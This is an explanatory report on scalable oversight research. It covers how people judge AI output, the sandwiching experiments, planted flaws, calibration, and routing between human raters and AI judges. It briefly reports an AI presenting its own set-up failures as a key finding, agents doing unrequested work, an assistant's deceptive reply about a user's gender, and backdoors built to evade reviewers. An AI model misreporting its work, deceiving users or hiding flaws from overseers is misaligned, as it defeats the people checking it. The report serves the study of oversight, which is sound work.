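The developers often used their knowledge of an agent's weaknesses before the agent wrote anything. One kept a list of things it must never delete. Others divided jobs into pieces small enough to test separately, or wrote the most difficult part themselves. One said they had a sense of what the agent got wrong and what it almost always got right, which helped them decide how much guidance to give. Another had learned that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for.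 The agent's tone was little help, because it sounded confident even when it was wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed the developers in July and August 2025, and today's agents may fail in different places, so an overseer has to keep relearning where they fail.

Overseers also need to know how they behave when working with AI. Ma and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a five-level scale, how much control they usually kept when working with AI, then rated what each person did on the same scale. Novices claimed 1.08 levels more involvement than the researchers observed, while experts were almost exactly right on average. Part of the gap may arise because participants were describing their normal jobs, not this unfamiliar task. Participants who had more trust in AI beforehand were also much more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better.

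Overseers also need to know how their reliability compares with the AI's. In *AI Knows Best*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from the recruitment site Prolific to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise mentions something specific the student did and credits effort, not natural ability. After studying these guidelines, each person judged 100 responses, 20 without help and 80 with a suggestion from GPT-4. The researchers arranged for 80% of the suggestions to be right.

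Without help, the tutors scored 69.6% and the others 71.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. With help, the tutors averaged about 72% and the others about 75%. The tutors rejected 18% of correct suggestions, compared with 11% for the others. They also followed fewer of the wrong suggestions, 70% compared with 80%. But wrong suggestions were much rarer than correct ones, so the tutors lost more by rejecting correct suggestions than they gained by resisting wrong ones. Anyone who had accepted every suggestion would have scored 80%, better than either group.

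The tutors' unaided answers show why overruling the AI was likely to be a mistake. Of every 100 responses, the AI would be right on 80 and wrong on 20. Working alone, tutors got about 20 of the 80 wrong and about 10 of the 20 right. They would therefore disagree with the AI on about 30 responses and be right on only 10 of those. Overruling the AI makes sense only for someone who can tell those 10 from the other 20. This depends on how well a person's confidence tracks their accuracy, which researchers can measure.

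### Why expertise helps in one study and not in another

When working without AI, the tutors in the tutoring study did no better than the other participants, so they had no measurable expertise to contribute on this task. They were also young, with an average age of 22, and everyone had just studied the same guidelines. The study shows what may happen when people have professional experience but no advantage on the task, so it doesn't establish that expertise makes people worse overseers. In the data-science study, by contrast, the experts did know things that the novices didn't.

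The accuracy of the AI matters as well. If people had rejected and followed suggestions at the same rates, but the AI had been right a fraction p of the time, their expected scores would have been:

tutors: 0.819p + 0.305(1 − p)
others: 0.892p + 0.204(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 0.58. If the AI had been less accurate than that, the tutors' scepticism would have been an advantage. The same behaviour can therefore look stubborn or wise, depending on how accurate the AI is.

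Expertise may also help less in some fields than in others. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices and are prone to much the same biases. This claim is too broad for grammar or logic, where Kruger and Dunning found large differences, but it is more plausible in fields where people rarely learn whether they were right.

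Research on productivity is just as mixed. Ma and colleagues cite studies in which AI helped less experienced workers most, and others in which experts gained more. In one study, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Testing candidates on the task, with the AI they will supervise, would be a better way to choose overseers than relying on job titles or self-assessments.

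### When experts disagree about the verdict

Such a test needs correct answers to score people against, and experts don't always agree on them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. After spending 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and comparing practice ratings, each psychiatrist separately rated every answer on eight five-point scales, including correctness, empathy and likelihood of harm.

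The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. For all ratings together it was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. On average, the psychiatrists differed most over answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over answers about ADHD.

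Agreement was lowest on whether the chatbot had been clear about its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 answers that another gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, the first said that a high score required the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if it didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. The third cared most about whether an answer would encourage the person to seek help.

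If one psychiatrist gives a 2 and another gives a 4, the average of 3 matches neither psychiatrist's standard. A reward model trained on such averages would learn a policy that nobody had chosen. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would resolve the disagreement, because one expert would have to give up a defensible view. They recommend that experts state their approach before rating, and that developers keep the separate ratings and treat disagreement as a reason for closer human review.

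Some of the disagreement could still be avoided by asking clearer questions. All three psychiatrists could presumably agree on whether an answer says "I am an AI". Whether every answer must say so is a policy question, which a developer can decide openly instead of leaving it to an average of ratings. The likelihood of harm is a factual question, but it depends on what a user would do after reading an answer, which nobody in the study could observe. As one psychiatrist put it, "There's no blood test for a good response". The three psychiatrists also rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how closely each would have agreed with their own ratings a month later.

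Expert disagreement also complicates the tutoring result. Chen and colleagues took their reference answers from two senior tutors, who agreed on most responses, and a learning scientist, who settled the rest. A tutor who overrode "correct" advice was disagreeing with these experts. Many of these overrides were probably mistakes, but the scores don't show whether a tutor misapplied the guidelines or had a different view of good praise.

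## How can judgement be measured when the right answer is uncertain?

To score a judge, researchers need a reference answer that they treat as correct, but oversight matters most where nobody can supply one. If someone could reliably tell whether a 15,000-line change to a payments system was safe, the developer would ask that person instead of an engineer who has only one afternoon to review it.

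Researchers therefore test judges on questions whose answers they can find another way, and assume that people judge similarly when no answer is available. That assumption gets weaker as AI systems surpass the people who write the answers.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested testing oversight on tasks where an AI knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between those of the two groups. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. At the end, the experts check how well the non-experts did.

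*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) repeats Cotra's example of an experiment in which people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical book. They might accept only answers that the model gives consistently and backs with reasonable evidence, but they couldn't be sure that this was enough. Everyone may one day be in that position with a more capable system. In the experiment, though, a doctor can check afterwards whether the advice they accepted was sound.

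Nobody had yet tried the idea, so Bowman and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group of five people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice exams at school, university and professional level. The other group of five answered questions from QuALITY, a set based on stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, though a story would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The model had 52 billion parameters and was far weaker than today's.

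| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat the model's own best score by about ten points on both tasks. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each answer option separately, as a true-or-false question, and reset the conversation between questions to check whether its answers contradicted each other. Participants working on the stories asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

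The table covers four people per task because the researchers left out the best performer in each group. Those two scored 84% and 89% without help, so they already had the knowledge or skill that participants were meant to lack. Leaving them out fits the design but makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. The samples were also small. On 100 questions, a score of 78% has a margin of error of about eight points.

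The experiment departed more seriously from Cotra's plan by showing participants the right answer after every question, so they could find out which tactics worked. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, which suggests the feedback taught them little. But the experiment didn't test whether people can tell, without an answer key, when their method has become reliable enough to use. People overseeing a system more capable than every expert would have to judge this correctly on the first attempt.

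Suitable tasks are also getting harder to find. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty sets of test questions for their study of human and AI judgement, and wanted only those on which a model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a set because the model scored too high, as it did at spotting backdoors in code (95.8%). Sandwiching needs experts who are still clearly better than the AI, and it can only study mistakes that those experts can recognise.

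### What to score

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference answer. Accuracy can be badly misleading when most of the work is fine. If one code change in 100 has a serious flaw, a reviewer who approves everything is 99% accurate but catches none of the flaws. Measuring two other rates reveals this problem. The catch rate is the share of flawed changes that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags.

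Calibration error measures how far people's stated confidence is from their accuracy. Bowman and colleagues had participants choose one of five confidence levels, from 25% to 100%. If 39% of the answers at the 42% level are right, that level is off by three points, and the calibration error is the average over all five levels. On MMLU, the model's help raised people's accuracy from 57% to 75%, but their average confidence rose more, from 54% to 80%, and their calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points. The group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 questions and was right on only 81% of them. On the timed stories, the calibration error fell from 17 to 7 points, mainly because people working alone had underestimated their accuracy, putting it at 38% when they got 49% right.

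A well-calibrated judge can still be of little use. Someone who reports 70% confidence in every verdict and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but their confidence doesn't show which verdicts to check again. Identifying those verdicts depends on discrimination, which researchers usually measure with AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.73 for the confidence that Sonnet stated and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. For people, the researchers used agreement within a panel of three raters and got 0.64. This signal was coarse, because three raters choosing between two options can only split 3–0 or 2–1.

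Lowering every stated confidence by ten points would change a judge's calibration but not their discrimination, because the verdicts, ranked by confidence, would stay in the same order. An overseer who learns to be less overconfident therefore doesn't necessarily get better at spotting their own mistakes.

Measures of reliance compare a person's verdict with the AI's advice. Over-reliance is the share of wrong suggestions that the person follows, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that they reject. The over-reliance figure can overstate the AI's influence, because people can make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its answer. The tutors in the tutoring study followed 70% of wrong suggestions, but they would have got about half of the responses with wrong suggestions wrong anyway, so the suggestions account for only about 20 of the 70 percentage points. To measure the AI's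 influence, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the advice. They can ask each person for a verdict before showing the suggestion, or test a comparable group that gets no help.

### What people add to an AI

A developer who already has an AI judge needs people who are right when the AI is wrong. Shi and colleagues measure this with two quantities:

opportunity: Ω = P(human right and AI wrong)
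risk: R = P(human wrong and AI right)

Sonnet scored 65.3% and the unassisted panels scored 62.5%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Starting from the panels gives the same total, 62.5 + 15.5. Both were wrong on the other 22.0% of questions, so choosing between them could not have helped.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding when to take the panel's answer over Sonnet's. Doing so improves the result if the question belongs to Ω and worsens it if the question belongs to R. Taking the panel's answer every time would gain 12.7 points and lose 15.5. A rule that took the panel's answer on half of the Ω questions and a fifth of the R questions would gain about 6.4 points and lose 3.1, for a total of 68.6%. The rules that Shi and colleagues tried rarely did that well.

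The panels were right on about 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, they would have been right on 62.5% of them, the same as their overall accuracy. Both were wrong on 22.0% of the questions, compared with 13.0% expected by chance. Shi and colleagues call the difference, nine points here, the excess joint error. Questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, but a second model's errors overlap with the first's even more. On the questions held back for testing, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and the human panels. Choosing the right answer whenever either one had it would have given 74.9% accuracy with the two models, and 78% to 79% with a model and people. The opportunity was relatively large on questions about deceptive AI behaviour, while the risk was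 large on questions about bias and fairness.

The researchers chose these questions because models do badly on them, so the 12.7% figure does not show how often people would correct AI work in general. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong, because the researchers required only that at least 90% of them be correct. If the AI answers correctly and the panel repeats a mistake in the reference answer, the AI is marked wrong, the panel is marked right, and the question counts towards Ω. Such cases could in principle make up most of the 12.7%, but only if nearly every wrong reference answer led to one.

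The problem gets worse as the AI improves. Suppose a flawless AI takes a test in which 5% of the reference answers are wrong. It scores 95%, and all its apparent errors are mistakes in the answer key. People who make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key will seem to be correcting the AI. For a system better than every expert, a positive Ω could therefore come entirely from errors in the key.

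Mundane errors in handling data can also distort comparisons between groups of judges. Shi and colleagues found two in their own data, either of which could have been mistaken for an effect of AI help. On a set of factual questions, leftover answers from an earlier collection had given the unassisted panels about seven raters per question, against about three for the assisted ones. Larger panels vote more accurately. For example, if each rater is independently right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. On another set, the software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted raters' answers because they had typed them in a slightly different format. It discarded 0.08% in one of the assisted groups, where the interface restricted what people could type.

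### Planted flaws

A researcher who can't find every flaw in a piece of work can still add one and see whether the reviewer finds it. For example, the researcher might insert a security hole into a program that seems sound. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many others remain. Suppose a researcher plants 20 flaws in a long program, and the reviewer finds 15 of them, along with six that nobody planted. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewer catches 75% of both, so the program had about eight natural flaws and two remain. But if the reviewer catches only a quarter of the natural flaws, there were 24 and 18 remain. The researcher would see the same results in either case. People can plant only flaws they can think of, and these are likely to be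 easier to find than the kind Wentworth worries about, which nobody has ever noticed. A system more capable than its reviewers may make more mistakes of that kind.

The method also needs many planted flaws. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing as many as 14% of such flaws, at the 95% confidence level. Showing at the same level that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 catches in a row. Reviewers may also search much harder when every fifth program contains a planted flaw than they would in a job where a serious flaw turns up once a year.

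A reviewer who flags everything will catch every planted flaw, so the test must include sound work too. But researchers may be wrong about which work is sound. If they had used the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem as a sound example, they would have recorded a false alarm against anyone who spotted its error. Researchers should look into each apparent false alarm before counting it as a mistake.

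### Answers that arrive later

Sometimes a researcher only has to wait for the right answer and then compare earlier judgements with it. A mathematician can judge a long proof today, and a Lean version next month will show whether the theorem follows. A reviewer can predict whether a medical finding will hold up before another team repeats the trial.

Forecasts are the standard case. They are commonly marked with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The score rewards honesty, because a person who believes the chance is 70% can expect to average 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%. Many forecasts are needed to measure someone's judgement this way. If events that a person rates at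 70% happen 60% of the time, it takes about 80 such forecasts to distinguish that gap from chance.

Everyday oversight also reveals some of the right answers later, but they are a biased sample. When a reviewer rejects a code change, it never runs, so nobody learns whether the rejection was right. When the reviewer approves one, people discover only the flaws that cause visible trouble. Suppose a reviewer approves 100 changes, ten of them have flaws, and four of those cause failures within a year. The record will show 96% accuracy when the true figure is 90%. A backdoor that an AI had designed to stay hidden would be among the last flaws to appear, so the record would most overstate reviewers' accuracy on the failures that worry safety researchers most.

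Delay also makes the answers less useful. By the time a two-year forecast can be checked, developers will have replaced the system behind it several times, and the overseer's skill at judging the old system may not apply to the new one.

### Contradictions

Researchers can detect some of a judge's errors without a reference answer by checking whether the judge is consistent. For example, they can show a rater the same two chatbot answers twice, a week apart, with the order reversed. If one answer is more accurate than the other, a rater who changes their mind must have been wrong once. So if a rater contradicts themselves on 20% of such pairs, at least 10% of their verdicts are wrong. Similarly, if a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and, asked separately, a 55% chance of not happening, at least one of those forecasts must be wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

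This still works when the AI knows more than every expert, because nobody has to know which of the two verdicts was right. But it gives only a minimum for the error rate. A rater who always prefers the longer answer will never contradict themselves, but may be wrong every time the shorter one is better.

Agreement between different people has the same weakness. If two judges are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make unrelated errors, they will agree on 82% of them. Two judges who both trust confident prose can agree more often and be right much less often. Disagreement is more informative than agreement when the question has a single right answer, because at least one judge must be wrong. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers disagreed partly about what a good answer was, and people can disagree about that without any of them making an error.

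### A professional's standard

Much professional work has no single right answer, but people in the trade can judge whether it is good enough. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to Scale, one of the two organisations behind the index, the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, explains that human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with one that a paid professional produced for the same project. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects where the evaluators judge the AI's version to be at least as good. The best agent reached 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Anthropic reported a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model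 in November 2026.

Evaluators can judge the AI's work more easily by comparing it with the professional's version. Researchers could also use that version to test other judges. They could ask an ordinary overseer for a quick verdict on the AI's work alone, then see how often it matches the verdict of evaluators who had the professional's version and plenty of time. But the index can't be used to find the evaluators' own mistakes, because its results are their verdicts. It also counts work far better than the professional's the same as work that merely equals it. Evaluators may even mark down an AI's design that is better for reasons they don't understand.

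Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, uses its own staff's work as the standard. It gives models tasks from its daily business, and people grade the results by hand. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists six models and 11 tasks for the October 2026 round, with tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that graders checked the results against requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and that only a score of 100% would justify handing a task over to an AI. The two best models averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it.

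In a pilot experiment on other models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed it. To catch the mistake, a grader had to know how such experiments go wrong and check the set-up.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so hand grading revealed a large difference that automatic tests had missed. The models also judged this work poorly, preferring their own output to better work by people. Epoch's graders could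 see the faults because they do these jobs themselves, an advantage they would not have with work that none of them could do.

Grading by hand is slow, so people can grade only a limited amount of work. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how few human grades a study needs if an AI grades everything and human experts grade a random sample. If the AI's grades account for 70% of the variation in the human ones, 65 human grades and 2,000 AI grades give an average as precise as 200 human grades alone. Adding more AI grades can't reduce the number of human grades needed below 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7). The method estimates how the experts would have graded all of the work, so the estimate will include any mistake they share.

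### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, suggest asking specialists to rule out answers in their own field, which is easier. For example, a cardiologist who can't say what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't heart disease.

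Suppose that a question has K possible answers and that each belongs to a different specialist's field. The researcher picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the answer is the one in their field. If the specialist says yes, the researcher has the answer. If the specialist says no, that rules out one of the K − 1 wrong options, each with equal probability. Now let r be the share of these "no" cases in which the specialist has ruled out the very answer that the AI gave. This can't happen when the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, its answer is one of the K − 1 wrong options, so the chance is 1/(K − 1). Therefore

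r = (1 − accuracy) / (K − 1)

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)r

If specialists rule out the AI's answer on 10% of four-option questions, the AI is right on 70% of the questions, even though nobody has supplied any of the right answers. The same arithmetic works for a human overseer who picks from the options.

Ruling out one option conveys less than giving the answer, so the method needs more verdicts. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of ordinary answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many, where K is the number of options. That is about four times as many with four options and an accuracy of 70%, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

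Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing exam questions. On one medical set, they used 300 exclusions to estimate the accuracy of OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model at 92.7%, which matched the result from the full answer key. On a harder general set, the estimates from three runs averaged 77.0%, close to the true 78.0%, but varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. The researchers generated the exclusions from the answer key instead of asking specialists, so the tests confirm the arithmetic but don't show how often real specialists would be wrong.

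Even a modest error rate would matter. Suppose there are four options, and specialists wrongly say no to one in ten of the questions whose answer is in their field. An AI that is right 90% of the time would then appear to be right about 82% of the time. A flawless AI would appear to be right about 90% of the time, because each of the specialists' mistakes lowers its score under the formula.

The method also requires every answer to fall within one specialist's field. Yin and colleagues suggest using it to trace software bugs by asking each component's engineers to confirm that the fault isn't in theirs. But if a payments system fails because of how two components interact, every engineer may honestly confirm this. A system that surpassed all the specialists might find many of its best answers between their fields. Each specialist could then correctly report that the answer was outside their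 field, but none could say whether it was right.

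## Does help from an AI make people better judges?

A second AI can help an overseer by pointing out possible flaws in the work before the overseer judges it. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to critique summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in computer code. According to Shi and colleagues, CriticGPT improved individual people's performance, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. AI critics that report more of the real bugs also tend to invent more false ones.

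Researchers call it complementarity when people and an AI judge better together than either does alone. The two main ways to pursue it are assistance and routing. Assistance means showing people something from an AI, such as a critique, evidence or a suggested answer, before they give a verdict. Routing means deciding, case by case, whether to use the person's verdict or the AI's.

Three recent studies tested both and reached quite different results. The studies are not fully independent, because the researcher Rishub Jain helped to lead all three.

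### Sending the doubtful cases to people

In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people and an AI judged the same 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference answers, with three people voting on each sentence. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for the job. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate".

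The AI did this 50 times for every sentence. On average, about 33 attempts followed the required format, and the most common verdict among them became the AI's answer. The AI's confidence was the share of these attempts that produced that verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 attempts, the AI's confidence was 61%.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Raters without AI help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. The researchers then used the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62%, and the raters' majority vote everywhere else. This sent 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%, so the gain over the whole set was

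280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

This raised the total to 89.3%. When the raters also saw evidence the AI had found, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the total reached 91.3%.

The 280 sentences were 15% of the set but contained about 111 of the AI's 236 errors. The other 125 errors were in sentences where the AI was confident, so the routed system never used a person's verdict on them. Those 125 errors make up about three quarters of the errors that remained at the end. Better help could not have removed them, because it would have reached only the people judging the 280 sentences.

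Two features of the study probably inflate the result. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, although a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. Some raters who saw the evidence had taken part in earlier rounds, so some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice.

### Evidence without a verdict

To find out which kind of help worked best, Jain and colleagues divided a pool of raters into ten separate groups, with about 72 people taking part in each. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

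- One group saw only the AI's search results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
- Six saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence.
- One saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 doubtful sentences. The study reports every figure except the 45%, which follows from the overall scores.

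| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. The loss from over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Raters who saw only the evidence gained less when the AI was right, but did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Search results alone made little difference (68.7%), possibly because people had to find the useful passages themselves. Raters who saw arguments for both sides scored 64.9%. They had at least twice as much text to read as any other group, and the AI had not been trained to argue for a given side.

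Giving raters an AI's evidence may be safer than giving them its verdict, because an AI can collect good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. In one example of the AI's output, the claim is that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. One quotation puts an adult's daily need at 40 mg, and another puts the amount in 100 grams of strawberries at 58.8 mg. A rater can judge the claim from these two numbers without knowing what the AI concluded. The software also checked that every quotation matched its source word for word, so the AI could not invent a passage, though it could still choose a misleading one.

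The interface warned raters in several places that the AI's output could mislead them, but those who saw its reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much and made mistakes as a result. In a further test, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Where the AI was wrong, these raters still did significantly worse when they saw its reasoning and verdict than when they had no help.

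The case for evidence alone is promising but not very strong. The gain from 67.3% to 73.3% had a p-value of 0.023, so a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the help had no effect. But the researchers tested nine forms of help, and if none had worked, there would have been a roughly 19% chance of at least one differing this much from no help. The study was also too small to rule out that evidence made raters a few points worse when the AI was wrong, and the benefit disappeared once raters had more practice.

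### Four questions out of 952

Fact-checking might simply suit this kind of teamwork. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested a much wider range of questions. These covered long stories, graduate-level science, obscure facts, difficult puzzles, and whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The AI judge was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 420 people recruited through Prolific answered the same questions without the researchers' AI help. They could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

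On the 952 held-out test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of three people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or four questions, more than GPT-5-mini alone. One of the two best rules gained three of those questions on facts that people could look up online and one on graduate-level science. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain may well be zero.

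People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The rules could not identify those questions because GPT-5-mini's confidence was often about as high when it was wrong as when it was right. On the suspicious transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The rules therefore used GPT-5-mini's answer at least 93% of the time.

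Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. With the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test questions, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above GPT-5-mini's 37.7%.

Most of that gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. On questions that GPT-5-mini got right, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points, from about 44% to 61%. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, from about 19% to 25%, which could be chance. GPT-5-mini was right on 37.7% of these questions, so the overall gain breaks down as

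0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 = 6.6 + 3.3 = 9.9 points

Two thirds of the improvement was on questions where the AI had already given the developer the right answer. A person who repeats that answer adds nothing to the combined system. After routing, the best majority-vote result on these questions was 41.0% with the two suggested answers and 41.8% without them.

The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. Wrong suggestions could hinder people. On tedious questions, people used them as a shortcut instead of working carefully. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when it was right.

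The other kind of help was to split up the question. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller tasks, answered them, and asked a person to answer those where its confidence was below 80%. It then combined all the answers into a final one. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the story questions and 10 on the online facts, though this meant only four and two more correct answers. On graduate-level science, the number of correct answers fell from six to one out of 12.

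On the suspicious transcripts, this procedure got none of the 17 questions right. GPT-5-mini had based the smaller tasks on the topic of each conversation instead of on what the assistant was doing. If a user had asked for gardening advice, for example, the smaller tasks were about gardening. Nobody was asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so even careful answers could not help.

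### How help can remove useful corrections

Shi and colleagues tried to fix some of these problems in a larger study, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on their 3,957 safety-related questions. Some raters had no help. Others saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The researchers put these answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage raters from deferring to its top answer. For a third group, Gemini split the questions into smaller tasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and explained how each task related to the original question.

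Help changed overall accuracy only a little. The majority vote of three raters was right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller tasks. But it changed which questions people got right. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the majority vote was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On questions that Gemini got wrong, the figures were 36.2% and 21.8%. On questions that the AI got right, help was associated with gains of 7.3 points for Sonnet and 11.5 for Gemini.

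Weighting these changes by how often each AI was right and wrong gives the change in overall accuracy:

Sonnet: 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points

Gemini: 0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 = +2.0 points

Gemini's help looks mildly useful by this measure, but the people it helped were less useful as a check on Gemini. With perfect routing, combining Gemini with unassisted raters would score 76.6%, while combining it with assisted raters would score about 71%. For Sonnet, the figures are 78.0% and about 72%.

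These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study on Prolific, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned raters at random. The groups may therefore have differed in ability or effort. For example, all the unassisted judgements about whether a household robot should carry out a task came from just 11 people. But Jain and colleagues divided one pool of raters between conditions and found a similar pattern, which makes it more likely that the help itself caused much of the fall.

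Hiding Sonnet's confidence and the order of its preferences did not make people independent. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deceptive AI messages, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. Gemini's smaller tasks often left people with little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers.

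One question about deception shows how a plausible reason can mislead people. An AI assistant had given a user an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, the assistant replied that it had no information about their gender. The reference answer was that the reply was deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet suggested that the reply was truthful because the assistant didn't know the user's gender. Sonnet also listed the correct interpretation as an alternative, but two of the three assisted raters chose the wrong one.

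Splitting up a question can also create new mistakes. In one case, three raters had to identify a Danish film director from the gaps between his birth year and those of two other Danes. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only the smaller tasks it had split the question into and some of its answers to them. Each rater started from a different suggested fact and chose a different wrong director.

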